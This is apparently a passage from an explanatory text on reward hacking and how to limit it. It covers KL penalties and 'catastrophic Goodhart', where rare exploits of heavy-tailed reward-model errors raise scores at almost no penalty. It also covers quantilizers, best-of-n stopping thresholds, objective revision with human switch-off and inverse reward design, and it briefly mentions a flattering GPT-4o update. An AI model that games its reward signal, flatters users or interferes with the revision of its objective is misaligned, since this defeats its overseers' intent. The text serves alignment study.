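Developers of language models more often rely on a KL penalty. Whether the penalty protects true value depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as true value plus an error, and ask how far a model can raise its score while incurring only a small penalty.

They distinguish *heavy-tailed* errors, where enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare, from *light-tailed* ones, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size. Suppose the chance that an ordinary answer has an error above *t* is 1/*t*³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−*t*) in the light-tailed case. Both rows below describe a model that raises its average score by at least 10 by behaving normally almost all the time and occasionally producing an answer with an enormous error.

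| Minimum error exploited | Share of answers that exploit it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With light tails, the divergence stays at about 10 no matter how extreme the error is. With heavy tails, it shrinks towards zero as the model exploits larger errors less often. The model can then reach any average score with almost no penalty, even though nearly all its answers are no better or worse than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them, and they think training would more likely move the model much further from the reference.

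The result is much more encouraging when the errors have light tails. If the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

The same distinction matters for quantilizers, because accepting only outputs that score above some threshold amounts to quantilizing. Kwa and colleagues find that if the errors are independent and have much heavier tails than true value, then as the threshold rises, the accepted outputs end up no better on average than random draws from the base distribution. A quantilizer with a very small *q* may therefore avoid disaster but offer no improvement over the base distribution.

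Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for meaningless text that the larger model would overrate. Using the best example in 1 per cent of answers would have increased KL divergence by 13.35 units and raised the average score by less than 0.03. A stronger search might have found a worse example, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of the length they used.

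Light-tailed errors are not enough, because the errors can depend on quality. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but scores mediocre ones erratically, overrating them as often as it underrates them. Selecting for high scores then yields mostly mediocre answers, because they receive nearly all the extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues think some such dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw over-optimisation even though reward models seem to have light tails.

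Putting an upper limit on the reward prevents the catastrophic case, but the limit can also misspecify the objective. For example, a reward that counts all losses above a certain size as equal gives a trading program no incentive to avoid the largest ones.

Another option is to penalise changes in the situations a system reaches instead of changes in its choices. Suppose a delivery robot takes one wrong turning and then drives normally all day in the wrong district. Its choices would differ little from its usual behaviour, even though it spent the day in very different places. Kwa and colleagues report that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan found that penalties on choices can fail and proposed penalising the situations visited. If that penalty also uses KL divergence, it has the same weakness with heavy-tailed errors, because visiting a disastrous place once in 100,000 trips barely changes the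 overall pattern of places visited.

Developers can also stop optimising before true value falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies best-of-*n* and two softer variants, and calls the best stopping point the *hacking threshold*. Under its assumptions about the distribution of scores, true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. If it rises and then falls, a developer can locate the single peak efficiently by measuring true reward at different settings.

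Those measurements are the hard part, because human judgements are expensive and a cheaper judge may share the reward model's mistakes. The threshold found on one set of requests may also be wrong for another.

Soft best-of-*n*, one of the softer variants, chooses randomly among the sampled candidates but gives high scorers better odds, so a single overrated candidate does not always win. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots from images and instructions, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. Some settings raised this by 8 or 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain.

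All these methods treat distance from familiar behaviour as a warning sign. An unusually good answer may be as far from the reference model as an exploit, in which case a penalty on distance penalises both equally.

### Revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved theorems about the harm from omitting attributes from a robot's objective, then gave two ways to avoid it. In the simpler one, the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If the objective also values the included attributes correctly, any increase in the score then raises true value by the same amount.

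In their recommendation example, the system would then have to stop once it had used up its remaining budget, at a total of about 19.5, instead of continuing to 14.1.

The rule can also prevent useful trades. Suppose revenue and quality still start at 2 each, but diversity and well-being start at 6.78 each, which uses the whole budget and gives a total of 17.6. The system cannot raise revenue or quality without taking resources from one of the protected attributes, so it improves nothing. More basically, the rule requires identifying what the system must not change, and the designers may have left those things out of the objective because they could not list or measure them. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain hard to do reliably.

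Their other method lets a person look at the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new objective or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the next check. The safest choice with such a robot is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only when it needs the resources for something in its objective.

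If the robot is efficient, the person should include in its objective the attributes where a little more of the budget would currently add the most value. Small improvements in the score are then certain to raise true value. As the included attributes grow, their advantage over the omitted ones shrinks, and the person has to change the objective before further optimisation starts to lower true value.

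The two methods together can reach the best possible state. In each round, the person gives the robot an objective with only the attributes that have the most and the least to gain from extra resources, and the robot leaves the rest unchanged. In the case where the whole budget is in use, the first objective might include revenue, at 2, and diversity, at 6.78. The robot moves both to 5, which raises the total from 17.6 to 18.8. A second round with quality and well-being raises the total to 20.

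The person never has to write an objective that covers all four attributes, but does need to know how much each one currently matters compared with what it takes to increase it. Someone who cannot measure well-being may not notice that it should be in the next objective. The robot also has to change the world slowly enough for the person to respond, and must not interfere with the person's ability to revise its objective. These requirements limit the robot's speed and independence.

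Language-model developers already revise objectives, for example by retraining reward models on new judgements, though without these guarantees. OpenAI could undo its flattering GPT-4o update because it still had the previous model, but when a system changes something in the outside world, there may be no earlier copy to restore.

### Treating the objective as evidence

A system could also allow for mistakes in its objective before anyone notices them. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which a robot uses its given reward as evidence of its designers' true objective. The method assumes that the designers chose a reward that led to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. A candidate for the true objective is therefore more plausible if pursuing the given reward in those situations would also have achieved that objective well.

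The designers of a hypothetical delivery robot reward short routes and test it only indoors. In a new building, the shortest route crosses a flowerbed and saves one minute. The designers may not mind damage to flowers, or they may consider it as bad as a 20-minute delay. Both possibilities fit the reward they wrote, since their test buildings had no flowerbeds. A cautious robot goes around the flowerbed and loses a minute, because the damage might be much worse than the delay.

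This relies on the robot considering objectives that include flowerbeds. If its candidate objectives cover only distance and delivery time, it will walk across the flowerbed. But a robot that considered every conceivable objective and always prepared for the worst case might never move, because anything it did would score badly under some objective, so the designers still have to decide which mistakes are plausible.

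*Another view of quantilizers* shows that worst-case reasoning can lead to quantilizing. Suppose people would take each of 100 actions equally often. One action scores 60, nine score 50 and the other ninety score 20. The scores never understate true value, and they overstate it by at most 1 on average, but nobody knows which scores are too high.

If the agent always takes the top action, all the error could fall on that action. Its score would then overstate its value by 100, making its true value −40. If the agent picks at random from the top ten, their average score is 51 and the average overstatement is at most 10, so the expected true value is at least 41. Picking at random from all 100 guarantees an expected value of only about 22. The best guarantee comes from picking among the top ten, which is what a 0.1-quantilizer does. If even the best guarantee were below zero, the agent would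 do better to do nothing.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. Earlier work had tried to make best-of-*n* safer by keeping the selected answers close to what the model would normally write. This method instead subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers the reward model is uncertain about. The penalty helps only when the reward model shows signs of uncertainty about the answers it misjudges. OpenAI's sentiment scorer, which favoured wedding parties, was probably very confident in its high scores for them. The penalty may also discourage novelty by lowering the scores of good but unfamiliar answers.

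Designers who are unsure how much each value matters can also give each one diminishing returns in the objective. Suppose revenue, quality, diversity and well-being share a budget of 20 units, and the objective weights diversity at 0.5 and the others at 1. Maximising the weighted sum of the amounts gives diversity nothing, while maximising the weighted sum of their square roots gives diversity about 1.5 units and the others about 6.2 each.

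If all four values are equally important and true value is their product, using the simple weighted sum leads to zero, while using square roots preserves 57 per cent of the best possible result. If the simple weighted sum is correct, using square roots loses about 4 per cent. Square roots therefore reduce the harm from a wrong weight at the risk of a small loss, but they don't help when a value is omitted. An objective that leaves out diversity gives it a weight of zero, so diversity gets none of the budget under either rule.
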